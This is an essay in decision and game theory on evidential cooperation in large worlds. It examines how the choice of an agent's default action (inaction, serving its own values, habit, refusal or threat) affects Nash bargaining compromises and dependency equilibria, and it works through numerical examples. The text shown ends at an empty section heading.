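# Evidential cooperation among agents with different default actions

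## Evidential cooperation and the place of the default in it

Evidential cooperation is the proposal that an agent should help the values of other agents who reason much as it does, even when neither side can affect the other, because its choice to help is evidence that they are helping in return. The idea in its present form comes from Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). Its full name is now evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the research, which lists a small body of work, gives the earlier name as multiverse-wide superrationality. The proposal comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, and uses tools from game theory to divide the gains from cooperation. Those tools require specifying each agent's default action, which is what it would do if it did not cooperate. Agents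 who never meet may disagree about what that action is.

### A dilemma against a near-copy

Two players sit in separate rooms. Each can either take $1 or give the other player $3, which the organiser pays. Whatever the other does, a player who takes the dollar ends up $1 richer than if she had given. But if both take, they get $1 each, and if both give, they get $3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual advice from game theory is to take the dollar.

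Now suppose the players are near-copies of each other, with the same habits of thought and the same information, differing only in things like a forgotten childhood memory or skill at basketball. A player who decides to give should then expect the other to give too. Under evidential decision theory, she should pick the action with the highest conditional expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability given that she chooses it. Let p be the probability that the other player gives if she gives, and q the probability that the other gives if she takes. Giving is worth 3p dollars and taking is worth 1 + 3q dollars, so giving is better whenever p − q exceeds one third. The difference p − q is her evidential influence on the other player. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.05, as they might be for near-copies, giving is worth $2.85 and taking $1.15.

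A causal decision theorist objects to using two different probabilities. Nothing the player does can affect the other room, so the chance r she assigns to the other player's giving is the same whether she gives or takes. Giving is then worth 3r dollars and taking is worth 1 + 3r, so taking is worth a dollar more however alike the two minds are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperation with a psychological twin as auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a good sign about what the twin does but has no effect on it. This is the standard reading of the causal theory, though some revised versions, such as Wolfgang Spohn's, recommend cooperating.

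Gibbard and Harper, and then Lewis, noticed in the late 1970s that the twin dilemma has the structure of Newcomb's problem. In that problem, someone can take just a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she foresaw that the chooser would leave the thousand. People who leave the thousand tend to end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that the chooser could have taken the thousand whatever the closed box contained. Philosophers lean towards the causal view. In a survey that Bourget and Chalmers published in 2014, about 30 per cent endorsed taking both boxes and about 20 per cent endorsed taking only the closed one.

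In the standard counterexample to evidential reasoning, a gene makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Gum itself protects slightly, so 89 per cent of carriers who chew die, compared with 99 per cent of carriers who don't. Chewing is evidence of having the gene, but one should clearly chew. Oesterheld gives two answers. First, the correlation in the medical case comes from a gene that influences the choice, whereas near-copies act alike because they reason the same way, and some decision theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a near-copy. Second, people in the medical study presumably chewed because they felt like it, so someone who decides by reasoning about the study learns little about her genes from her decision. The second answer is a better defence of evidential decision theory, because appealing to other decision theories amounts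 to replacing it.

A causal decision theorist can justify cooperating with some copies of herself. If she knew that someone would copy her tonight and set her against the copies tomorrow, she would commit today to cooperating, because her commitment would cause all of them to cooperate. But she can't affect an agent in a distant part of the universe this way, because that agent won't be copied from her future self. Evidential cooperation therefore requires a theory that gives weight to non-causal evidence, or at least some credence in one. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist’s Wager* that altruists who mostly believe the causal theory should still act on the evidential one when enough similar agents exist, because the stakes are then much higher under the evidential theory.

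### From one twin to a very large universe

With enough players, the argument works even if they are not near-copies of each other. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter described a game for twenty people. In Oesterheld's simplified version, each participant sends in either C or D. Each C adds $2 to the winnings of each of the other nineteen, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. If all send C they get $38 each, and if all send D they get $5 each. By the same calculation as before, cooperating pays if it makes each of the others more likely to cooperate by at least 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a thousand participants, a quarter of a percentage point would be enough. Hofstadter called cooperating on these grounds superrationality.

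Oesterheld combines this with a premise from cosmology. Several physical theories imply that the universe is vastly larger than the part we can observe, and perhaps infinite. It would then contain a great many civilisations, some of whose members think about problems like this one in roughly the way humans do. Leslie (1991) had already imagined a double of himself in the other half of a universe, and wrote of "quasi-causing" what the double does. Oesterheld's argument does not require doubles, because weak correlations with many agents are enough. Suppose 99.99 per cent of distant agents do not correlate with us at all, but a billion do, and our cooperating makes each of those one percentage point likelier to cooperate. We should then expect ten million more cooperators.

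Distance even helps evidential cooperation, because the more a player knows about what the others will do, the less evidence her own choice gives her about it. On Earth, people usually know a good deal about each other before they choose. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has an excellent record of prediction and tells a participant in Hofstadter's game that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. The participant's own letter is then almost no evidence about theirs. Nobody can get such information about agents beyond the observable universe.

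One objection is that we may correlate only with near-copies, who would mostly share our values and leave us nothing to trade. Oesterheld replies that a way of making decisions is compatible with almost any set of values, so two agents can reason alike about cooperation and want quite different things. This seems right, but it only concerns which minds are possible. The argument depends on how strongly existing minds correlate, which nobody has measured.

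Even if the correlations exist, cooperation must still produce gains, and these come from the same sources as in ordinary trade. One source is diminishing returns. An agent who cares only about reducing suffering may live where little suffering remains. She can do one more unit of good by her own values, or 100 units by the values of agents who care about art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art may live in a world already full of it, where much suffering would be easy to relieve. If each works on what the other cares about, both do far better. Another source is comparative advantage, which doesn't require diminishing returns. If each of two agents can produce slightly more for the other's values than for its own, both gain by swapping. All of this assumes that the agents care about what happens in places they will never see.

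In the simplest version, every agent chooses between making b units of value for itself and making c units for each of k others picked at random, and all agents make the same choice. If they all help, each can expect to be helped k times, so helping is better whenever kc is greater than b, with no priority given to the agent's own values.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) drops the symmetry assumption. In a large universe, an agent is rarely the only one with its values. If it cooperates, the others who share those values probably cooperate too, and each of them diverts resources to other agents' goals. The agent therefore has to compare what it gains from agents with different values with what it loses through agents with its own values, weighting each by how common it believes those agents to be. The direct effect of its own action hardly matters. If it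 is certain that all the others share its values, it has nobody to trade with.

### Alice, Bob and the room for a deal

In Treutlein's smallest example, adapted from one by Stuart Armstrong, Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each cares about what both of them do, and each can divide their own units between Alice's values and Bob's.

The example assumes additive separability, meaning that an agent's total utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent's action. So what Alice does for Bob is worth the same to him whatever he does for himself. This assumption is natural between places with no causal contact, but some values violate it. Someone who cares about the average happiness of all beings everywhere cannot value a local change without knowing about the beings elsewhere. Similarly, someone who only wants the Riemann hypothesis to be proved once, anywhere,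 cannot value a local proof without knowing whether it has been proved elsewhere.

Alice's utility is the number of units that go to her values. Bob has diminishing returns in each place, where x units spent on his values give him √(2x). When each serves only their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. Bob's fifth unit adds little to his utility, while the first unit Alice spends on his values adds much more. If Alice spends one unit on Bob's values and Bob spends two on hers, both do better, with Alice getting 11 and Bob about 3.86.

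| | Alice spends on Bob | Bob spends on himself | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each serves own values | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| A first swap | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3.86 |
| Same total for Bob, spread evenly | 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.85 | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 |

The feasible payoffs are all the pairs of utilities that Alice and Bob can produce through some combination of their actions. A feasible pair is Pareto optimal if neither agent can do better without the other doing worse, and the Pareto frontier is the set of such pairs. The first swap is not on the frontier, because the third row gives Bob more without giving Alice less. A unit spent on Bob does the most good where less has already been spent on him, so an allocation can be Pareto optimal only if both places spend the same amount on him.

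That still leaves a range of points on the frontier. At one end, Alice gets 10, the same as in the selfish outcome, and Bob gets 4.47. At the other, Alice gets 12.5 and Bob gets 3.16, the same as he gets in the selfish outcome. Every point in between is better for both than the selfish outcome, but Bob prefers the first end and Alice the second.

The Nash bargaining solution takes a disagreement point, the list of payoffs if all the agents take their default actions, and picks the feasible point that maximises the product of the agents' gains over it. If the disagreement point is the selfish outcome, the solution maximises (Alice's utility − 10) × (Bob's utility − √10). This happens when about 8.15 of Alice's units and 3.15 of Bob's go to Alice's values, so that Alice gains 1.31 and Bob gains 0.68.

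One reason to maximize a product rather than a sum is that utilities have no natural unit. Doubling all of Bob's utilities leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. It can change which outcome has the largest sum, but it doubles every product, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Nash's rule is also Pareto optimal, leaves nobody below the disagreement point, and does not depend on which agent is called Alice. It is the only rule that has all these properties and meets one further condition, for instance that deleting options that would not have been chosen does not change the choice.

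### Bargaining theory without bargaining

Alice and Bob cannot exchange offers or hold each other to a bargain. Treutlein concedes that evidential cooperation involves no explicit bargaining, but he defends using a theory of negotiated agreements because the agents must still arrive at one compromise out of many.

A puzzle of Oesterheld's illustrates this problem. Three players who reason alike have cake and can post pieces to each other, but not messages. The first has one strawberry cake and one vanilla, and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The second has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both equally. All three are better off if the first ends up with one strawberry cake and two vanilla, the second with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. But infinitely many other divisions also leave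 all three better off, so if the first player posts a strawberry cake to the second, it is unclear what she should expect in return. In the symmetric dilemma, she could expect the other player to do the same as her. Here the players have different cakes and preferences, so she can't. Evidential decision theory alone does not settle the question, because many of these compromises can be dependency equilibria, roughly sets of shared expectations that give no agent a reason to act otherwise.

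The agents need a focal point, an option that each can expect the others to pick because it stands out. Treutlein thinks that a bargaining rule based on a few plausible conditions could serve as one, and that a rule economists on Earth have already found is more likely than most to occur to reasoners elsewhere. He admits that this is a judgement about psychology, without a game-theoretic proof. If the agents share such a rule and the facts it applies to, they can carry it out without communicating. For Alice and Bob, the Nash solution is also the outcome they reach when each independently maximises Alice's utility plus about 1.92 times Bob's. Each works out this weight and spends 1.85 units on Bob.

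Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, after putting these on a common scale, for instance by giving each the same variance. This comes close to agreeing on weights directly, without a disagreement point. Treutlein agrees that everyone must maximise the same sum, since otherwise some possible gains are lost, but he objects to setting the weights by rescaling. In his example, two players each get 0 if both serve themselves. Their utilities already have equal variance, so they get equal weights, and the largest sum comes from an outcome that gives the first player −1 and the second 3. The first player therefore has no reason to take part. Treutlein argues that a compromise has to leave everyone better off than they would be without it.

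But that requirement, like Nash's rule, presupposes a fact about what happens without the compromise. In ordinary bargaining, this is what happens if talks fail, when the buyer keeps her money and the seller keeps the house. Evidential cooperators hold no talks that could fail. Treutlein takes the disagreement point as given when he sets up his model, but later says that it is unclear what the outcome without a compromise should be. The selfish outcome is an obvious candidate but not the only one, and the choice can determine whether a deal counts as an improvement. Suppose Bob believes that Alice, with no thought of cooperation, would have spent one unit on his values anyway. He would then expect √2 + √10, about 4.58, without any deal, so the Nash solution above, which gives him 3.84, would leave him worse off. Alice, who starts from the selfish outcome, thinks it gives him a gain of 0.68.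 "Better than without cooperation" has no meaning until they specify the alternative, and they can't communicate to agree on one.

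## What can count as the default action

There are at least six things Alice might do if she were not cooperating with Bob. She might do nothing. She might put all her resources into her own values, or carry on as she would have if she had never heard of evidential cooperation. She might have considered the idea and refused, which could still change her behavior. She might do something harmful to Bob's values because it improves her share of the compromise. Or she might cooperate with a smaller group that excludes him. For some agents, most of these are the same action, but for others they differ enough that a deal can look generous compared with one default and poor compared with another.

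Three agents with 10 units of resources each can serve as test cases. Alice is a pure maximiser, and Bob's values get nothing from her unless she decides to help him. Carol lives in a society where everyone gives half of what they have to strangers, and her 5 units happen to go to things Bob values. She follows the custom out of habit and does not value it for its own sake. Dan looks after a dam, which takes 1 unit of his resources to maintain. If he neglects it, a flood destroys things worth 4 units to Bob and nothing to Dan. Every dam keeper in his country learns to do the maintenance, and he has always done it without thinking about it. Alice and Carol could also each spend 1 unit to destroy something worth 4 units to Bob, while Dan can harm him only through the dam.

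The first number in each cell of the table is what the agent's own values receive. The second is how many units Bob's values gain or lose, compared with getting nothing from the agent and suffering no harm. This second number does not account for Bob's diminishing returns.

| Default | Alice, a maximiser | Carol, who gives by custom | Dan, who keeps a dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal inaction | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −4 |
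| Own values only | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, −4 |
| Habit, with no thought of evidential cooperation | 10, 0 | 5, 5 | 9, 0 |
| Refusal after considering it | 10, 0 | 5, 5 or 10, 0 | 9, 0 or 10, −4 |
| Threat | 9, −4 | 9, −4 | 10, −4 |

Smaller groups have no row because what Bob gets from them depends on what the group wants.

Three of Alice's five rows are identical because a pure maximiser has no habits apart from maximising, and she goes back to maximising if she refuses to cooperate. Treutlein assumes agents who maximise expected utility. For such agents, taking the disagreement point as given does little harm until threats or smaller groups are considered. For Carol and Dan, it causes problems even before then.

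### Doing nothing and serving oneself

In the simplest games, doing nothing and serving one's own values are the same action. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* compares cooperating with "doing nothing" in a version of the $1-or-$3 dilemma. A player who does nothing keeps her dollar, which is also the best she can do for herself. But Finnveden's general definition of the default is to optimise for one's own values while ignoring any evidential reason to help others.

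Another of Finnveden's examples shows the difference between an own-values default and literal inaction. One agent cares only about paperclips, and a distant agent cares only about staples. The first agent can make paperclips for $6 each or staples for $1 each, so with $6 she can make one paperclip or six staples. Finnveden says she gives up one paperclip by making the six staples, so he is comparing that choice with her own-values default. If her default were literal inaction, she would have made no paperclips anyway, and she would give up nothing by making staples. But she would not actually leave the $6 unspent, so using inaction as the default badly understates her loss.

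What counts as inaction also depends on how the agent's environment works. In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, Nguyen and Aldred imagine three agents with different options, one of whom chooses between clapping her hands and doing nothing. They suggest that she redescribe this as a choice between giving money and keeping it, because the other agents face that choice too. If the arrangement were reversed and her money went to the others unless she clapped, she would give by doing nothing. Similarly, if Carol's society deducted her half automatically, her inaction would leave Bob with 5 units.

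Inaction seems a natural default on Earth because, as someone suggests in the online discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, most people don't interact with most people, so everyone expects people to leave each other alone. That makes inaction a good focal point among strangers who have few effects on each other, but a worse one for an agent like Dan, whose neglect floods a valley.

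The own-values default is a better candidate. Treutlein points out that agents would plausibly choose it if nobody's choice were evidence about anybody else's. Under additive separability it is also easy to identify, because Alice can find her best action without predicting what the others do, and apart from ties there is only one. Bob can work it out from her values and options without knowing anything about her upbringing, which is a considerable advantage when agents will never observe each other.

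It does require Bob to know whether Carol follows the custom out of habit or because she cares about honouring it, and her behaviour so far would look the same in either case. If she cared about honouring it, giving away half would be part of doing what is best by her own values, and her own-values default would leave Bob with 5 units.

A self-serving default action can also benefit others. Nguyen and Aldred give the example of near-copies, whose default action would already benefit us. On their account, we gain from influencing distant agents to cooperate only if enough of them "would otherwise do something worse from our perspective". Cooperation with an agent can therefore add little if its default action is already very good for its partners.

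### Habit and refusal

Few people are pure maximisers. Most pay taxes, keep promises, maintain dams or give to charity, often without asking whether this promotes their values. The best prediction of what such agents would do without evidential cooperation is usually what they were doing before they heard of it.

How much Carol and Dan seem to contribute depends on whether their default is their habit or serving only their own values. Suppose a compromise asks Carol to spend 6 units on Bob's values and keep 4. Compared with serving only her own values, she gives up 6 units and Bob gains 6. Compared with her habit, she gives up 1 and he gains 1. Now suppose the compromise asks Dan to maintain the dam and spend 2 more units on Bob. Compared with serving only his own values, Dan gives up 3 units and Bob gains 6, because the flood does not happen. Compared with his habit, Dan gives up 2 and Bob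 gains 2. Whether customary giving is evidence that anyone else gives is a separate question.

The habitual default describes how an agent acted before she had heard of evidential cooperation. By the time she is deciding whether to take part, she can't return to that state. If she refuses, she will be acting as someone who has considered cooperating and decided against it.

Often that makes no difference. But thinking about cooperation may lead Carol to ask, for the first time, what she gets from giving away half of her resources. If she finds no good answer, she may refuse to cooperate and also abandon the custom, leaving Bob with nothing instead of the 5 he would have received from habit. Dan may likewise notice that the dam uses up one of his units and protects nothing he cares about. It is equally possible that both refuse to cooperate but keep their customs, which is why their cells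 in the refusal row have two entries. To know which applies, Bob would have to know how firmly each of them would keep to a custom after examining it, and Carol and Dan might not know that themselves.

Finnveden concedes that naively optimising for one's own values may be the wrong alternative to compare with, since an agent that refuses one scheme of cooperation could look for another that suits it better. Alice might turn down a compromise that includes Bob and still cooperate with agents whose values are closer to hers. She would then be neither idle nor selfish, and Bob might do better or worse than if she had kept everything for herself.

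### Threats

An agent adopts a threat default to shift the compromise in its favour. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, two people have $10,000 each, and one of them has a button that destroys all of the other's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. If she had no hope of changing his behaviour, she would have no reason to press the button, and both would keep their money. But suppose their default is the outcome in which she presses it, leaving her with $9,500 and him with nothing. Sending her $1,000 then counts as a gain of $9,000 for him.

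John Nash made the idea precise in 1953, and Treutlein adapts it to evidential cooperation. Each agent first picks a default action. The resulting payoffs serve as the disagreement point for the Nash bargaining solution, which determines each agent's final payoff. At the threat point, no agent could get a better final payoff by switching to a different default action. Nash showed that with two players there is always exactly one such point. Treutlein believes that at least one also exists in his model, but says there may be several with more than two agents.

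Nash also derived the threat point from general conditions on how a bargaining rule should behave. One of them is that restricting a player's default options, while leaving the possible compromises unchanged, should never make that player better off. The own-values default violates this condition. Suppose that Alice loses all her default options except giving up 1 unit of value to harm Bob by 4. That is now the best she can do for her own values, so her default changes from 10 for herself and 0 for Bob to 9 and −4. If the agents can trade value one for one and split the gains evenly, she ends up with more than before, because Bob's default payoff has fallen further than hers. Accepting Nash's condition is therefore a reason to let threats count, although finding that result repellent is a reason to doubt the condition.

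Treutlein doubts that threats belong in evidential cooperation. Using a threat as the default action presupposes that an agent can credibly commit to an action it would rather not take, and people often can't. He also thinks it reasonable to say that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion. If so, they should not measure their gains from a deal against the threatened outcome. Distance weakens threats further, since Alice can't tell Bob about hers. But he leaves the question open. If distant agents choose a compromise by working out how a negotiation would have gone, they might also work out what each side would have threatened.

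Dan is a harder case than the woman with the button because we can't tell from his action which default he has adopted. He would neglect the dam if he wanted to threaten Bob, but he would also neglect it if he considered only his own values, since that saves him a unit. The own-values default and the threat default also coincide in one of Treutlein's examples, which has three players, because the action that is best for each player also gives the other players the least.

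### Trade, extortion and the choice of a default

People have long argued over whether particular offers are trade or extortion, and Armstrong, in *Extortion and trade negotiations* (2016), traces much of the argument to disagreement about defaults. In his analysis, one party can either let the default happen or make a threat. The other party can surrender or resist, and if she resists, the first can carry out the threat or back down. The threatener likes surrender best, while the victim would rather have had the default. Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than backing down or never making the threat. The threat is extortion because carrying it out would leave the victim worse off than the default. Someone who walks away from a trade also hurts the other side, but only by leaving it at the default.

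The same conduct can therefore count as extortion under one default and as trade under another. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans' default was that there were no nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviets' default was that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. When a company wants to cut pay, the union points to a long-standing policy of paying decently, and management replies that the company's default is to make a profit and that its industry is in decline. Armstrong's negotiators also try to change the default while negotiating. One says he would accept the terms himself but can't be sure of controlling his army once it arrives.

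Armstrong's most useful case for evidential cooperation involves a photographer who has pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back for a large sum. This looks like blackmail, but if the couple wandered into a picture of something else, he could say he is charging for the favour of suppressing it. What he would have done with no prospect of payment seems to matter, just as it matters whether Dan neglects his dam to save a unit or to put pressure on Bob. Armstrong then supposes that no photographer goes looking for couples, but that those who don't happen to work near popular meeting places go out of business. The survivors profit from compromising pictures without having planned to. Their motives would not settle whether they are extortionists, and a distant agent's motives might not settle whether its harmful default is a threat.

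### What would happen and what should

In these disputes, "default" can mean two things. An agent's factual default is what it would do without the cooperation in question. Its normative default is the action others ought to use as the baseline for measuring its contribution, because the agent has a right or a duty to act that way. The two are often the same, which makes them easy to confuse.

What someone would do and what they should do can give different defaults, as in a case from the discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*. A child is drowning in a pond, and a passer-by offers to pull him out for $1,000. Suppose the passer-by would otherwise walk on. Compared with that outcome, the child's parents gain enormously by paying, and the offer is a trade. One participant replies that the default is saving the child, because that is what someone should do. Compared with that default,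 the parents lose $1,000 by paying and gain nothing. The passer-by doesn't meet all of Armstrong's conditions for a threat, since he loses nothing by walking on, but the parents would end up worse off than under this default if they refused to pay. Everyone in the dispute could agree on the facts, including what the passer-by would otherwise do, and still disagree about the default.

Carol and Bob could have the same kind of dispute over her 5 units. Bob says she would have given them anyway, so a compromise in which she gives 6 contains only 1 unit of cooperation. Carol agrees that she would have given them, but says that she owes him nothing and that it would be perverse to give her less credit for being generous than Alice gets for giving the same amount after a lifetime of keeping everything. Both complaints are reasonable, and no further fact about Carol would settle who is right. Bob's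 accounting weakens the bargaining position of anyone who follows a generous custom, while under Carol's he would be giving something in return for units he was going to receive anyway.

With Dan the positions are reversed. Dan can say that the resources are his and that he has no obligation to maintain a dam for someone he will never meet, so he should get credit for the 4 units that the valley is worth to Bob. Bob can reply that nobody earns credit for not flooding a valley. They may both know that Dan was going to maintain the dam anyway.

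Habit and refusal are factual defaults, because each describes how an agent would behave in certain circumstances. Literal inaction and the own-values default can be factual or normative. As a prediction, the own-values default is right about Alice and wrong about Carol. As a norm, it means that agents may spend their resources as they like and deserve credit for everything they do for others. Carol can accept this norm while predicting that she won't follow the own-values default herself. A threat default is factual if the agent would do the damage, but it is hard to defend as a norm because it would entitle agents to credit for refraining from harm.

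Evidence can in principle settle a factual disagreement. If Bob thinks that Carol's custom would survive her refusal to cooperate and Carol thinks it wouldn't, at least one of them is mistaken. Information about how people in her society behave after questioning their customs would bring their views closer together. They are too far apart ever to exchange that information, but each can still form an estimate and revise it on learning more.

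Some factual defaults are less definite than this suggests. Armstrong describes two people who will both die unless they trade water for food. He asks whether death can be the default when neither would let it happen, or whether the default is some minimal trade that keeps both alive. A similar problem arises for an agent firmly convinced by the case for evidential cooperation. She is almost certain not to refuse, so asking what she would do after refusing means imagining someone who reasons differently, and that person could reason in more than one way.

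Normative disagreement can persist however much evidence there is. People on Earth often get around it by adopting a convention. Armstrong suggests that choosing exactly the right default matters less than choosing one, because once everybody knows the default, they can adjust their expectations and behaviour. Distant agents can't openly agree on a default, so they can at most predict which one the others will adopt.

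That prediction is a factual matter, even when the default is a norm. Bob might conclude from his beliefs about societies like Carol's that she almost certainly counts her customary 5 units as a contribution. He could still think she is using the wrong default.

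## What evidential decision theory requires, and what it leaves open

Under evidential decision theory, an agent ranks her actions without treating any of them as the default. When Alice decides how to divide her 10 units, she evaluates keeping everything in the same way as spending 1.85 units on Bob. For each option, she considers what Bob is likely to do given that she takes it, and she picks the option with the highest conditional expected utility.

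The default affects Alice's decision through her beliefs about Bob. Suppose she is certain that he will do his part of the Nash bargaining solution if she does hers, which gives her 11.31. If she keeps everything instead, she gets 10 plus whatever Bob spends on her values in that case. She should therefore cooperate only if she expects him to spend less than 1.31 units on her values when she keeps everything. Bob's threshold is much lower. Cooperating gives him 3.84, and serving himself gives him 3.16 plus whatever Alice's spending on him adds in that case. Because he has diminishing returns, 0.23 of a unit from her would make up the difference.

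Each agent needs a belief about what the other does by default, but not about their own default. If Alice has always spent a unit on Bob out of habit, Bob has to consider whether she would still do so if he refused to cooperate. Alice can ignore the habit, because she compares cooperating with all her other options, including keeping all 10 units. The dispute over whether Carol deserves credit for her customary 5 units doesn't affect how anyone ranks their options either. Bob's decision depends on whether he would get those 5 units if he refused.

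### Dependency equilibria

Alice's beliefs about Bob can't be arbitrary, because he is choosing in the same way and has beliefs about her. In an equilibrium, everyone's beliefs and choices are consistent with one another. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing her own action while the others' actions stay the same. For example, suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

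Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, proposed a different test. He had thought of it 24 years earlier and put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. A dependency equilibrium is a single probability distribution over all the combinations of actions the players might take. Every action that has positive probability must have at least as high a conditional expected utility as any alternative. For two players, let p(b | a) be the probability that the other plays b given that I play a, and u(a, b) my utility if we do. Then for every action a that I might take, and every alternative a′,

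Σ p(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) u(a′, b),

where each sum runs over the other player's actions, and the same must hold for her. In a Nash equilibrium both sides of the inequality would use the same probabilities for the other player. Here they can differ. The probabilities describe what the players believe, and nobody has to randomise.

Spohn's solution for the prisoner's dilemma includes an equilibrium for every x from 0 to 1, in which each player cooperates with probability x. A player who cooperates thinks the other cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2, and a player who defects thinks the other does so with probability x/2. Both actions then have a conditional expected utility of 1 + x. The evidential influence is one half in all of these equilibria, but the players' payoffs range from 1, when both defect, to 2, when both cooperate, so knowing how strongly their choices correlate is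 not enough to tell which equilibrium they are in.

Spohn admits that such equilibria look like causal nonsense, because they seem to require each player's action to influence the other's. He answers that the players' states of mind may have a common cause. In a later paper, *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give the example of two criminals with a long career together. The criminals have had many chances to form linked expectations, and they need not drop these when the police put them in separate cells. Distant agents have no such shared history. Treutlein traces the dependence between them to similar ways of reasoning in similar situations, which one could regard as an abstract common cause. That may be enough for a correlation, but it gives distant agents less reason than the criminals have to expect exactly the same things.

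### Beliefs about actions nobody takes

The definition so far doesn't cover actions that have probability zero. If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that the other cooperates given that I defect is zero divided by zero. Leaving out the comparison would make any action a player is certain to take pass the test. Spohn instead approximates the certain belief by a sequence of beliefs that give every action a positive probability, and compares the limits of the conditional expected utilities.

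Suppose the players in the dilemma think there is a 99 per cent chance that both cooperate and a 1 per cent chance that both defect. A player who defects is sure that the other defects too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating 2. Now suppose they instead assign the remaining 1 per cent to outcomes in which only one player defects, half a per cent for each player. A player who defects is sure that the other cooperates, so defecting is worth 3 and cooperating about 1.99. As the 99 per cent rises towards 100, both beliefs approach certainty that everyone cooperates, but cooperating remains the better choice only under the first.

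An outcome is a dependency equilibrium if at least one sequence of beliefs supports it. The definition therefore leaves open what the players think would happen if they did something unexpected, although the case for cooperating depends on it. Spohn and colleagues also define the equilibrium with Popper measures, which take conditional probabilities as basic. This version separately specifies what a player believes about the others given an action she is certain not to take.

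How a definition treats unplayed actions affects which outcomes qualify as equilibria. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency equilibria*, start from a version in which the conditional expected utilities of all of a player's actions must approach the same value, even for actions she doesn't take. They apply it to a game in which two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. The Bach lover gets 2 if both choose Bach, 1 if both choose Stravinsky and 0 if they go separately. Both choosing Bach is a Nash equilibrium, and Spohn accepts it. The stricter version excludes it, because the Bach lover's expected utility from choosing Stravinsky can never exceed 1 and so cannot approach the 2 she gets from Bach. Portakal and Windisch then allow approximations that are not genuine probabilities. This readmits the Bach outcome, but it also admits outcomes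 of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player cooperates and the other defects, even though the cooperator would do better by defecting whatever she believed. Spohn's inequality avoids both problems, since it accepts the Bach outcome and excludes one-sided cooperation.

### From two players to eleven

Treutlein extends the definition to players who are unsure of each other's values. Each player has a type, which covers her values and her situation. She knows her own type and has beliefs about the other players' types. Her conditional expected utility averages over their possible types as well as their actions.

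The corresponding version of Nash equilibrium is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each type's action is best for it given everyone else's strategies. Under additive separability, each type's best action is the same whatever the others do, so the own-values default is the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium, apart from ties. Treutlein also shows that a dependency equilibrium must be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if nobody's action is evidence about anybody else's at any stage of the approximating sequence. This gives the own-values default stronger theoretical support than its rivals, but only in a world without correlations. Where there are correlations, someone who refuses to cooperate might still do something other than the own-values default.

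Treutlein illustrates the definition with a game for two types. A cooperative action is worth 2 to every player, and a selfish action is worth 3 to every player of the actor's own type and nothing to the other type. Each player thinks any other player is equally likely to be of either type. For simplicity, Treutlein considers only beliefs under which players of the same type act alike. Let p be the probability that the other type cooperates given that I do, and q the probability that it cooperates given that I am selfish.

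With two players, cooperating gives me 2 from my own action. The other player adds 1 on average from the chance that she shares my type, and p from the chance that she doesn't, for a total of 3 + p. Being selfish gives me 3 from my own action, and the other player adds 1.5 and q in the same way, for a total of 4.5 + q. Cooperation is worth at most 4 and selfishness at least 4.5, so even a perfect correlation can't make cooperation better. I am certain of my own type, so on average three quarters of the pair share my values, and the other type's cooperation can't make up for what I lose when my own type cooperates.

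This changes with more players. Treutlein describes 10 players and gives 12 + 10p for cooperating and 18 + 10q for being selfish, but those figures fit ten other players, or eleven in all. The table shows the example recomputed for several numbers of players. Its last column shows how much p must exceed q for cooperation to be better.

| Players in all | Cooperating | Being selfish | If p = 1 and q = 0 | Influence needed |
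|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 + p | 4.5 + q | 4 against 4.5 | 1.5 (impossible) |
| 3 | 4 + 2p | 6 + 2q | 6 against 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 + 9p | 16.5 + 9q | 20 against 16.5 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 12 + 10p | 18 + 10q | 22 against 18 | 0.6 |

The miscount doesn't affect the conclusion. With either ten or eleven players, universal cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium if the players believe that the two types will either both cooperate or both act selfishly.

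The values of q show how a default can undo this. Suppose there are eleven players and I am certain that the other type cooperates if I do. If I also think that half of the time it would cooperate even if I didn't, perhaps out of habit, being selfish is worth 23 and cooperating only 22, so I should refuse despite that certainty. This is partly because I assume that players of my own type all do what I do, so each of them gives me one unit less when I cooperate. If my influence on my own type were only 0.1, an influence of just over 0.15 on the other type would be enough to make cooperating the better choice.

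Treutlein leaves it as an exercise to find the equilibria in which the players are uncertain. With eleven players, there is a symmetric equilibrium for every probability x that a type cooperates, with p = 0.6 + 0.4x and q = 0.4x. Each player's expected payoff is 18 + 4x. Since p − q is always 0.6, the same influence is again compatible with anything from no cooperation to full cooperation.

### The fallback behind a compromise

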